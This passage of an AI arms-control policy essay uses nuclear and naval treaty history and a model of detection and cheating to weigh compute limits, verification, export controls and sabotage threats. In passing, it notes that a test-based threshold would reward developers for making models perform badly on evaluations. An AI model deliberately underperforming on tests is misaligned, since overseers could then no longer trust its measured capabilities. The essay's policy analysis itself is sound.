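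The hardest disputes are over which side must give up something valuable first. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and license and inspect the rest (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive). Once the controls and punishments were operating, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks, and then consider how to enforce the ban, according to *501.BC Atomic/6–2246* (Smith, 1946), a report from the American embassy in Moscow.

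Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch proposed to proceed in stages, but the United States would make its largest concession only after the controls were in effect. He also insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. A United Nations commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none,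 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *1946*), but within weeks the plan had no prospect of taking effect.

A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Small or simultaneous steps can do little to help two rivals unless both want to complete the sequence.

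### How much detection is enough

Once a promise is in force, each side still has a reason to cheat. In the contest with a spending cap of 4, each side nets 46 if both comply and 25 in the full race, while a side that cheats alone nets 64. Suppose the two sides play this contest every period, and each values a gain in the next period only d times as much as the same gain today. If either is caught cheating, both return to the full race for good.

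A cheat gains 64 − 46 = 18 now. If its rival finds out, it loses 46 − 25 = 21 in every later period, which adds up to 21d/(1 − d) in today's terms. With a chance p of detection in each period, complying pays when

p × 21d/(1 − d) ≥ 18,

or

p ≥ ((1 − d)/d) × 18/21.

The threshold is the same whether a side plans to cheat once or to keep cheating until its rival catches it. The table gives the detection chance needed for several values of d. The last column gives the longest time a breach can go undetected before cheating becomes profitable, assuming that every breach is eventually detected.

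| Weight on the next period (d) | Detection chance needed per period | Longest tolerable delay, if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 7 periods |
| 0.8 | 21% | 3 periods |
| 0.7 | 37% | 2 periods |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1 period |
| 0.4 | Not even 100% is enough | None |

Patient rivals can manage with rather poor inspectors, which partly supports Wagman's view that verification need not be perfect. Impatient rivals need inspectors who catch nearly everything, and below d = 0.46 even certain detection is not enough.

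Frequent checks can make up for inaccurate ones. If d is 0.5 from one year to the next, it is about 0.84 from one quarter to the next. A side that inspects and can respond every quarter then needs only a 16 percent chance of detection each time, compared with 86 percent if it inspects once a year.

False alarms raise the detection chance needed to sustain the agreement. If honest behaviour looks like a breach in 5 percent of periods, the chance needed at d = 0.9 rises from 10 to 19 percent, because each side knows that the agreement may collapse whatever it does. Such an agreement would last 20 periods on average even if nobody cheated. The parties could agree to a milder response, such as three periods of racing followed by a return to the cap. A false alarm would then do less damage, but the threat would also be weaker, and the detection chance needed without false alarms would rise from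 10 to 35 percent.

The value of d depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next period in which to punish a cheat. If a government would normally give the next period a weight of 0.9 but sees an even chance that someone will have won the contest for good by then, its d is 0.45, just below the level needed for detection to deter cheating. A cheat that expects to win outright before its rival can respond has no reason to care about being caught. People fear this situation in AI, where a lead of a few months in recursive self-improvement might become permanent.

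A larger prize raises the detection chance needed to sustain the agreement, while a larger danger lowers it. With a prize ten times larger and the same cap of 4, the required chance at d = 0.9 rises to 17 percent, and below d = 0.61 even certain detection is not enough. If any racing exposes both sides to an accident in which each loses 10, a cheat gains only 8 and each side loses 31 per period in a full race. This lowers the required detection chance at d = 0.5 from 86 to 26 percent. Leaders who believe that advanced AI will be decisive but safe are therefore the hardest to hold to an agreement.

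When d is low, negotiators can set the limit far short of the decisive capability, so that a cheat would need several periods to reach it and rivals would have several chances to notice. They can also add a punishment that would hurt the cheat more than a resumed race.

### The escalator clause of 1936

The model assumes that a side either detects a breach or does not, but governments usually have to act on suspicion. Japan had walked out of the talks that produced the London Naval Treaty, so the members needed a way to respond if it built ships larger than they allowed themselves. Under Article 25, the escalator clause, if an outside power authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, any member could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others how far it meant to go and why. All the members would then consult to try to keep the departures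 small, and after three months each was free to act.

British officials feared that invoking the clause would bring down the whole treaty system. A 1937 State Department telegram, *500.A15A5/851a*, describes their plan to ask Japan to do nothing that would force other powers to invoke it. By early 1938 the members had reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the treaty's limit, and Japan refused to give any information. In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, his instructions to the American embassy in London, Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but held that Japan's refusal itself affected American security. The French government had been unable to establish the facts either, according to the State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/124*.

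A few days later Hull, in *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, proposed getting round the problem by having the members declare that Japan's silence left them no alternative but to accept the reports. They invoked the clause, and on 30 June 1938 the United States, Britain and France agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons, although Hull had told the British that the United States did not intend to accept any upper limit. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) records that the British minister responsible for the navy told Parliament that 45,000 tons was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest figure on which the three could agree. Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day.

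So the clause loosened the limit among the members without destroying it, but it did nothing to restrain Japan. *Navy Strength*, a press report from that April in Papers Past, reported that Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and warned that Japan might now have to build bigger ships. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The suspicion about Japan was therefore correct, and even the new limit was far too low to match the *Yamato*. War broke out in Europe in 1939, before any member had finished a ship of 45,000 tons.

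Hull's difficulty would have been smaller if the treaty had listed refusal to disclose as a trigger. An AI agreement with a clause about holdouts could include this trigger, for example by letting members relax their limits if a capable outsider refused to show how it was using its largest data centres. The members would still have to guess how far to relax their limits.

### The nuclear test moratorium

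Eisenhower's offer took effect on 31 October 1958, and within days the Soviet Union tested again. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said this freed the United States from any obligation. He added that it would not test for the time being and that he hoped the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet tests then stopped for almost three years. If Eisenhower had followed the model's rule and returned to the race for good at the first breach, the moratorium would have lasted about a week.

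The offer then expired without a treaty. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said the United States considered itself free to test from the end of that year but would announce any tests in advance. After that, no treaty or inspection system supported the restraint.

The negotiators in Geneva could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how experts from both sides agreed in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Telling a small test from an earthquake was harder, so the Americans also wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample 20 percent of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory,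 while the Soviet Union would accept about three.

These figures imply roughly 100 unidentified tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have a 20 percent chance of drawing a visit under the American quota and a 3 percent chance under the Soviet one. For a series of ten tests, the chance of at least one visit would be 89 percent under the American quota and 26 percent under the Soviet one. With the five visits Kennedy was willing to consider, it would be 40 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, though a visit might not have settled whether a tremor was a test. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was prepared to accept an imperfect system because it would be enough to discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. The Soviet leader,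 Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, so fear of exposing that weakness was as much a reason for the Soviet objection as fear of being caught cheating.

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Six days later, the US State Department's intelligence estimate *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) concluded that the Soviet military had been pressing for tests, probably most urgently for missile defence. Soviet leaders had apparently hoped that the Americans would resume first and take the blame. Soviet technicians had spent many months preparing the test sites in case they were needed.

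The Americans were less ready. Kennedy ordered tests to resume, but his offer to end all tests that produced fallout stayed open until 9 September. The first American test, in mid-September, was small and underground, and atmospheric tests resumed the following spring. In the meantime the Soviet Union fired a bomb of about fifty megatons, according to a chronology from ICAAD. The moratorium had forbidden explosions but not preparations, so the side that planned its exit gained a head start of several months. An AI company could gain a similar head start during a pause on training by continuing to collect chips and data and design its next model.

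Kennedy's conditional offer of June 1963 was narrower, covering only atmospheric tests, and had no expiry date. He called it "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help achieve one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev warmly praised the speech to the American negotiator the day after the two sides initialled the treaty.

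The offer helped bring about that treaty, but so did other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The two governments reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspectors. But Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers keep developing weapons, while France and China ignored it and tested in the atmosphere for years.

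### Making a breach expensive

In 1938 and 1961, the main response to an actual or suspected breach was to resume the race. A victim can do this without anyone's permission, but it also hurts the victim, who nets 25 instead of 46 for as long as the race lasts. Both sides would therefore gain by restoring the agreement soon, and a side that expects this has less reason to fear the consequences of cheating.

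A penalty that falls only on the cheat is more effective. Suppose a detected cheat loses 30 in the next period and also faces the full race. At d = 0.5, the required chance of detection falls from 86 to 50 percent. At d = 0.4, where the threat of racing is not enough by itself, a 69 percent chance is sufficient with the penalty. Among companies the penalty might be a fine or the loss of a licence, and among states it would usually be economic sanctions.

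However, somebody has to impose the penalty, and the Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan's punishments without a veto over them. A state also cannot threaten a sanction it already applies. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less to threaten unless it first relaxes the controls in return for Chinese restraint and threatens to restore them.

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, no permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. The Council lifted the sanctions in Resolution 2231, on terms that diplomats called snapback. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious Iranian breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking a decision.

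Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. By then Iran had built up more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. An automatic response can still come too late if the parties hesitate to start it. It also gives great weight to one party's accusation. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after it had left the agreement, and most of the Council refused to recognise its right to do so.

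### The threat of sabotage

If a short lead could decide the race, punishment afterwards may come too late. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can instead threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. A government that saw a rival trying to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else might first tamper with the project in secret, and could eventually bomb the buildings that housed it. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack and to put data centres far from cities.

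Suppose that, in the contest model, sabotage cancels a cheat's extra effort but not the cost of that effort. The cheat has then spent 16, has an even chance of winning, and nets 34 instead of 64. If the chance of successful sabotage is above 60 percent, cheating yields less than keeping the promise, even in a single round. Sabotage is the only response that works on a rival who gives no weight to the future.

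The saboteur still has to find the project in time and distinguish it from ordinary commercial work. Inspectors face the same problem, but they would at least be allowed inside. The damage may also be temporary. A computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. A finished AI model is harder to destroy than a reactor, because its owner can keep copies elsewhere.

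Mistakes would also be far more dangerous, because a false alarm could lead one nuclear power to bomb another, rather than to the wasteful race that follows a false alarm under an ordinary agreement. A leader who understands this may not carry out the threat, and a rival may count on that. Conversely, a government that expects an attack on its data centres might strike first, as Mueller fears governments might do if they expected a disarming nuclear strike.

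The most awkward problem for an agreement that depends on verification is that inspectors and saboteurs want much of the same information, such as where the chips are, how power reaches them and who can enter the building. A government that expects sabotage therefore has good reason to keep inspectors out. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country. This is evidence against an argument supporters could make, that the threat of sabotage might lead a government to be more open to prove its projects are harmless. But Iran was reacting to actual bombing, and a government that faced only the threat might choose differently.

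## What would be limited, and who would have to be covered

The nuclear test moratorium did not restrict preparations for testing. An AI agreement would also have gaps, which would depend on what it limited. A developer assembles chips, trains a model, refines it, uses it for research, and then sells access to it or publishes its weights. Negotiators could set a limit at any of these stages.

| Limit | What it restrains | How easily it is measured | What it misses |
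|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | A party's total computing capacity | Well for large data centres, poorly for small ones | Better algorithms, and what the chips are doing |
| Size of training runs | The creation of larger models | Well, if inspectors can see how chips are used | Better data, distillation, and models that improve by running longer |
| Refinement after training | Upgrades to existing models | Poorly, because much of it looks like ordinary use | Better prompts and better software around the model |
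| Automated AI research | The use of one model to build the next | Very poorly, since nobody has an agreed unit | Research by people |
| Deployment | Misuse by customers, and the income that pays for the next model | Well for public releases | Use inside the company |
| Spread of weights | Copying by outsiders | Well for publication, poorly for theft | Copies already made, and distillation |

Most detailed proposals rely on the size of training runs. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but a developer can calculate in advance how many operations the training will take. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI's *The least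 understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

Refinement after initial training is harder to police. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, and it looks much like the computing used to answer customers.

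The limit on automated research would matter most if recursive self-improvement is the main danger, but it is the hardest to write, because the same model might repair both a shopping website and a training program. A model also needs far less hardware to do research than to be trained. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. A limit on deployment would not help, because a company could keep its best model private and use it to build a better one. A speed limit like the one Amodei has proposed for companies would restrict the rate of progress instead of any one of these inputs.

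### Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran chose its limits by working backwards from breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated this at two to three months. They wanted to stretch it to at least a year for the first ten years, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond. Iran therefore cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it.

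The one-year breakout time depended on all of these limits together. The stockpile limit mattered because enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes about 70 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually dropped the limits, and by early 2023 American officials estimated its breakout time at about 12 days.

Negotiators could do the same for AI. They would choose a capability that nobody may reach, such as doing AI research without human help, and estimate how much computing it would take to get there from the permitted models. They would then restrict chips and models until a cheat would need, say, three years to reach it. If their estimate was three times too long, they would still have a year. They could allow stronger models in exchange for fewer chips, or weaker models with more chips. Permitted models resemble Iran's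 stock of enriched uranium, since the more advanced they are, the less work a cheat has left to do. Unlike enriched uranium, though, an AI model can also help to build its successor.

Suppose the forbidden capability takes a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A party with 100,000 chips would need about 290 days, and one with 10,000 chips would need about eight years. If better algorithms halved the required computing three times, the party with 100,000 chips would need about 36 days. An inspection system that takes four months to expose a secret run would catch the 290-day run before it finished, but not the 36-day run.

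### Better algorithms and stockpiled chips

How quickly three such halvings might happen is very uncertain. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms become about 1.6 times more efficient each year when data and model size are held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. The table shows what these rates would mean for the example.

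| Efficiency gain per year | Time for three halvings | Length of the run on 10,000 chips, if started a year from now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.4 years | 5 years |
| 3× | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 11 months | 9.5 months |
| 60× | 6 months | 48 days |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's estimate excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. The 60-fold figure describes how fast others can catch up with an existing capability, so it applies better to a laggard copying the leader than to a cheat trying to develop a new one.

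Even if algorithms improve at 3× a year, a cheat with 10,000 chips could finish in under three years instead of eight by waiting about two years for better algorithms and then training for 11 months. This works only if somebody keeps improving the algorithms during the wait, which is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips. Without such a restriction, keeping the breakout time at 290 days would mean cutting the permitted chips from 100,000 to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two.

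A limit on training runs might by itself slow algorithmic progress, but the effect is too uncertain for negotiators to count on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured gain to a few inventions that save more compute as training runs get larger. For example, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that measured progress would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. However, the experiments in the 2025 paper stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³. Capabilities also kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, as Epoch AI notes, probably because of better data.

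Parties can also accumulate chips while an agreement is in force. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If a pause stopped large training runs but let each party's computing capacity grow at that rate, the 290-day run would take 111 days after one year and 43 days after two. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, it would take 37 days after one year, about the same as after the three halvings.

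The prospect of a limit could make this worse, because states that expect one have a reason to buy chips early and hide them, as Barnett warns. Capping production would prevent the build-up, but most of the chips left unmade would have served ordinary customers. The parties would have to decide how much ordinary use to give up for more warning time.

### The naval ratios of 1922

Rivals who agree on what to limit still have to agree on how much of it each may have. They can freeze everyone at their current levels, which keeps the leader ahead, or set a common ceiling and let the others catch up.

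At the Washington naval conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the main naval powers stop building battleships and keep their fleets in roughly the same proportions. The treaty they signed in 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which set a ratio of 5:5:3 among the largest three. The powers scrapped dozens of ships to meet these limits.

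The parties had to negotiate what counted as existing strength. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but the Japanese insisted that it was complete. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The same dispute could arise over an AI model halfway through training or a data centre that has not yet received its chips.

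Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables and knew it would settle for 60. Japan also obtained a promise that the United States and Britain would not fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the 60 percent ratio because Japan could not match American shipbuilding, so a race would probably have left it with less. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority.

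The powers then competed in heavy cruisers, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. A 1930 treaty closed most of that gap. By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit" for all navies. The United States refused, because it had to defend two oceans and an equal total would have given Japan the stronger fleet in the western Pacific. Japan gave notice that December, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. They had held down battleship building for almost fifteen years, but the unequal ratio that made them acceptable to the United States was a major reason Japan left.

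American computing capacity is now roughly seven times China's. A freeze would preserve that ratio. A 5:3 limit in America's favor would let China more than quadruple its capacity while the United States added none. A common ceiling at the current American level would let China expand sevenfold.

An agreement could likewise freeze each company's models at their current level or set a common ceiling at the leader's level. A freeze would require a different ceiling for every company, and those at the bottom would have the most to gain by cheating. A common ceiling would be simpler and would give the laggards a reason to join. But Chinese companies trail by only six to nine months, so the American lead could disappear within a year. More companies would then be able to reach the forbidden capability quickly if they broke the agreement, which makes a common ceiling riskier unless negotiators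 set it well below the dangerous level.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty that would set a low limit on training for everyone. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than 1 percent the size of today's largest runs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Refining a model that existed before the agreement would be legal only up to 10²³ operations.

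The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours, so the ban depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, every member would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could find data centres with 10,000 such chips, are unsure whether they could find those with 1,000, and think finding any with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Members would also track new chips from the factory and could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

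The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would do the daily work and keep a list of approved training methods. A medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If a new algorithm made the thresholds too high, the director-general could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than 40 percent during a six-month deadlock on the council.

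The treaty would also restrict research on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips, but not applications such as medical diagnosis. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which is conceivable while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the restricted research.

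The treaty allows people to keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. A year later, Amodei attributed a drastic acceleration to AI's ability to build its successors. If Amodei is right, the treaty would now have to control how existing models are used, which its designers consider far harder than controlling training.

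Keeping the chips also keeps the breakout time short, because a government could expel the inspectors and start training in an existing data centre. The designers considered destroying the chips and the factories, which might have meant that a new attempt would take a decade or more. They decided that the benefits of running existing models were worth the shorter warning, provided members had the will to stop a violator.

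### The compute pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would rely more on the chips themselves. Its "compute pause button" is a set of controls that governments could use to stop training above a threshold. The paper mentions thresholds from other proposals, such as 10²⁵ operations for a run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. About 100,000 H100s have that peak speed, and at the useful speed in the example they would reach 10²⁵ operations in three days.

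Manufacturers would build some controls into the hardware. A chip could stop working when its licence expired, refuse to exceed a set number of operations, or exchange data only with a fixed group of other chips. A global registry would track chips from maker to owner, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Governments would add production quotas and export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion later.

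They also propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. This would give a developer that found a more efficient method a reason to hide it, or to make its model do badly on the tests.

Chips that enforce their own limits would reduce the need for foreign inspectors, which might make the plan easier for China and the United States to accept. But the hardware controls are not ready, and the millions of chips already in use lack them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable state. Until then, the pause button would depend on much the same inspections and records as the treaty.

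### Acting without every country

If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would soon catch up. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next contender might take a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could therefore start an agreement without others, but they could not ignore the others for long.

MIRI argues that not every country would have to join if the coalition controls what a holdout would need. Besides Nvidia's designs and Taiwan's factories, that includes the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and specialised memory, which three Korean and American companies dominate. The coalition would refuse to sell any of this to outsiders. It would also monitor its own data centres so that a holdout could not rent the computing power it couldn't buy. Member states could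 arrest their citizens for helping with banned research abroad.

The coalition would give countries that joined access to its computing power and help them pay for inspections. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and eventually sabotage, which is dangerous. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

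MIRI expects a holdout's computing power to shrink as its chips wear out. But if a fifth of the chips failed each year while algorithms improved threefold, the holdout's effective computing capacity would grow 2.4-fold a year. Those enforcing a blockade would also have to slow algorithmic research worldwide, or find the holdout's chips before its capacity grew large enough to matter.

China matters more than any other potential holdout. It already makes some of its own AI chips, and without it the coalition would in effect be an American export-control policy. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed, other countries might not automatically follow. In July 2026, 29 states signed up as founders of a Chinese-led AI organisation based in Shanghai. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, none was a major Western democracy, and President Xi Jinping used the occasion to promote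 open-source AI as a public good. A coalition that rationed chips and discouraged open models would be asking many of these countries to give up the open-source AI that China had just offered them.

### Open weights

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, use and modify. Once a developer publishes the weights, a coalition can no longer control who uses the model by controlling cloud access. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the treaty's 10²⁴ limit, many of them with public weights. To limit the damage, the treaty bans large modifications to these models, but people can still run them.

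Its exemption for small clusters makes this a serious gap. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000. So somebody could run one copy of a frontier-sized model without having to declare the hardware.

Deleting a dangerous model may not help, even if its developer kept it private. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a state that destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival. This is a strong reason to set limits before a dangerous model exists, and it counts against any plan to let companies keep building more capable models and stop just before they become dangerous.

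### Export controls as lever and obstacle

Export controls give the United States something to trade for Chinese restraint. Controls on chipmaking machines also keep the number of factories small, which makes new chips easier to track.

Export controls also hinder arms control. Chips smuggled to evade them leave no formal records, so future inspectors will struggle to find that hardware. The controls also encourage China to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot shut off. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) counters that China had been investing heavily in chips for years before the controls, and that there is little evidence it will catch up. The political obstacle may be larger, since Chinese leaders have little reason to accept limits from a government that is already trying to slow them down.

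On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers putting restricted models on servers abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. Although the rules were not yet final, exporters had to begin registering certain transfers the day they were proposed.

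Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state press, reports that the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. For most companies, the draft looks more like a licensing system than a ban. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

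The draft matters for arms control because it would give Beijing a legal way to stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. An agreement to limit the spread of weights would need such a power in both countries. The United States used its own version in June, when it blocked foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits that might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. A treaty could also use the distinction between using a service and receiving the technology, since a developer can monitor or cut off a service.

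But the Chinese rules, like the American ones, are non-proliferation measures that would restrict what leaves the country without limiting what Chinese companies build at home. They may also make talks harder. The trade expert Wendy Cutler, cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warned that the United States might soon retaliate. Each government could offer to lift its restrictions as part of a deal, but both could just as easily keep adding more.

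### The charge of locking in an advantage

Critics of these plans argue that the leading states would use safety to make their advantage permanent. The best-known precedent these critics cite is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most states agreed to do without nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power and a promise that the five nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. More than fifty years later, all five still have their weapons. India never signed, objecting that the treaty discriminated between states, and built its own bomb.

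China could accuse the United States of seeking limits on AI to preserve its own lead, and could cite American documents as evidence. In May 2026, Anthropic urged Washington to tighten its controls and "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and argued that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see the slowdown as a way to secure that lead.

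Other countries can object that the MIRI treaty favors the United States and China. An Indian or French laboratory would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run, and neither India nor France would have a vote on the council unless those two founders admitted it. American companies would keep selling their existing models, which are the best available, while nobody could legally train a competitor.

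Scher and colleagues answer that the council can grow and that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement, since it could no longer extend it. More fundamentally, they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its owner, so nobody loses anything by giving up the chance to build it. That argument persuades only people who already accept the danger. Anyone else would see the treaty as taking away something valuable and leaving the current ranking in place.

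Better terms could answer part of the objection. The parties could set a date for renegotiating the ratios, give other countries seats on the council from the start, or let China buy more chips provided it used them under inspection. The last option, which is the opposite of what Anthropic asked for in May, would shrink the American lead but let inspectors see more of China's computing.

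## How compliance could be checked

Selling China more chips under inspection would help the United States only if inspectors could find out what the chips were used for. Under most proposals, each party would declare its large data centres and the work they do. Inspectors would then have to check whether the declarations were true and complete.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this job into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre went undeclared. A cheat will target whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 95 percent of violations on three tasks and 30 percent on the fourth, the whole system would catch a cheat about 30 percent of the time.

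Scher and Thiergart (2024) organise *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* around three policy goals: locating the chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. They assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want checks that would make a forbidden training run take such a state more than 100 times as long.

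### Finding the chips

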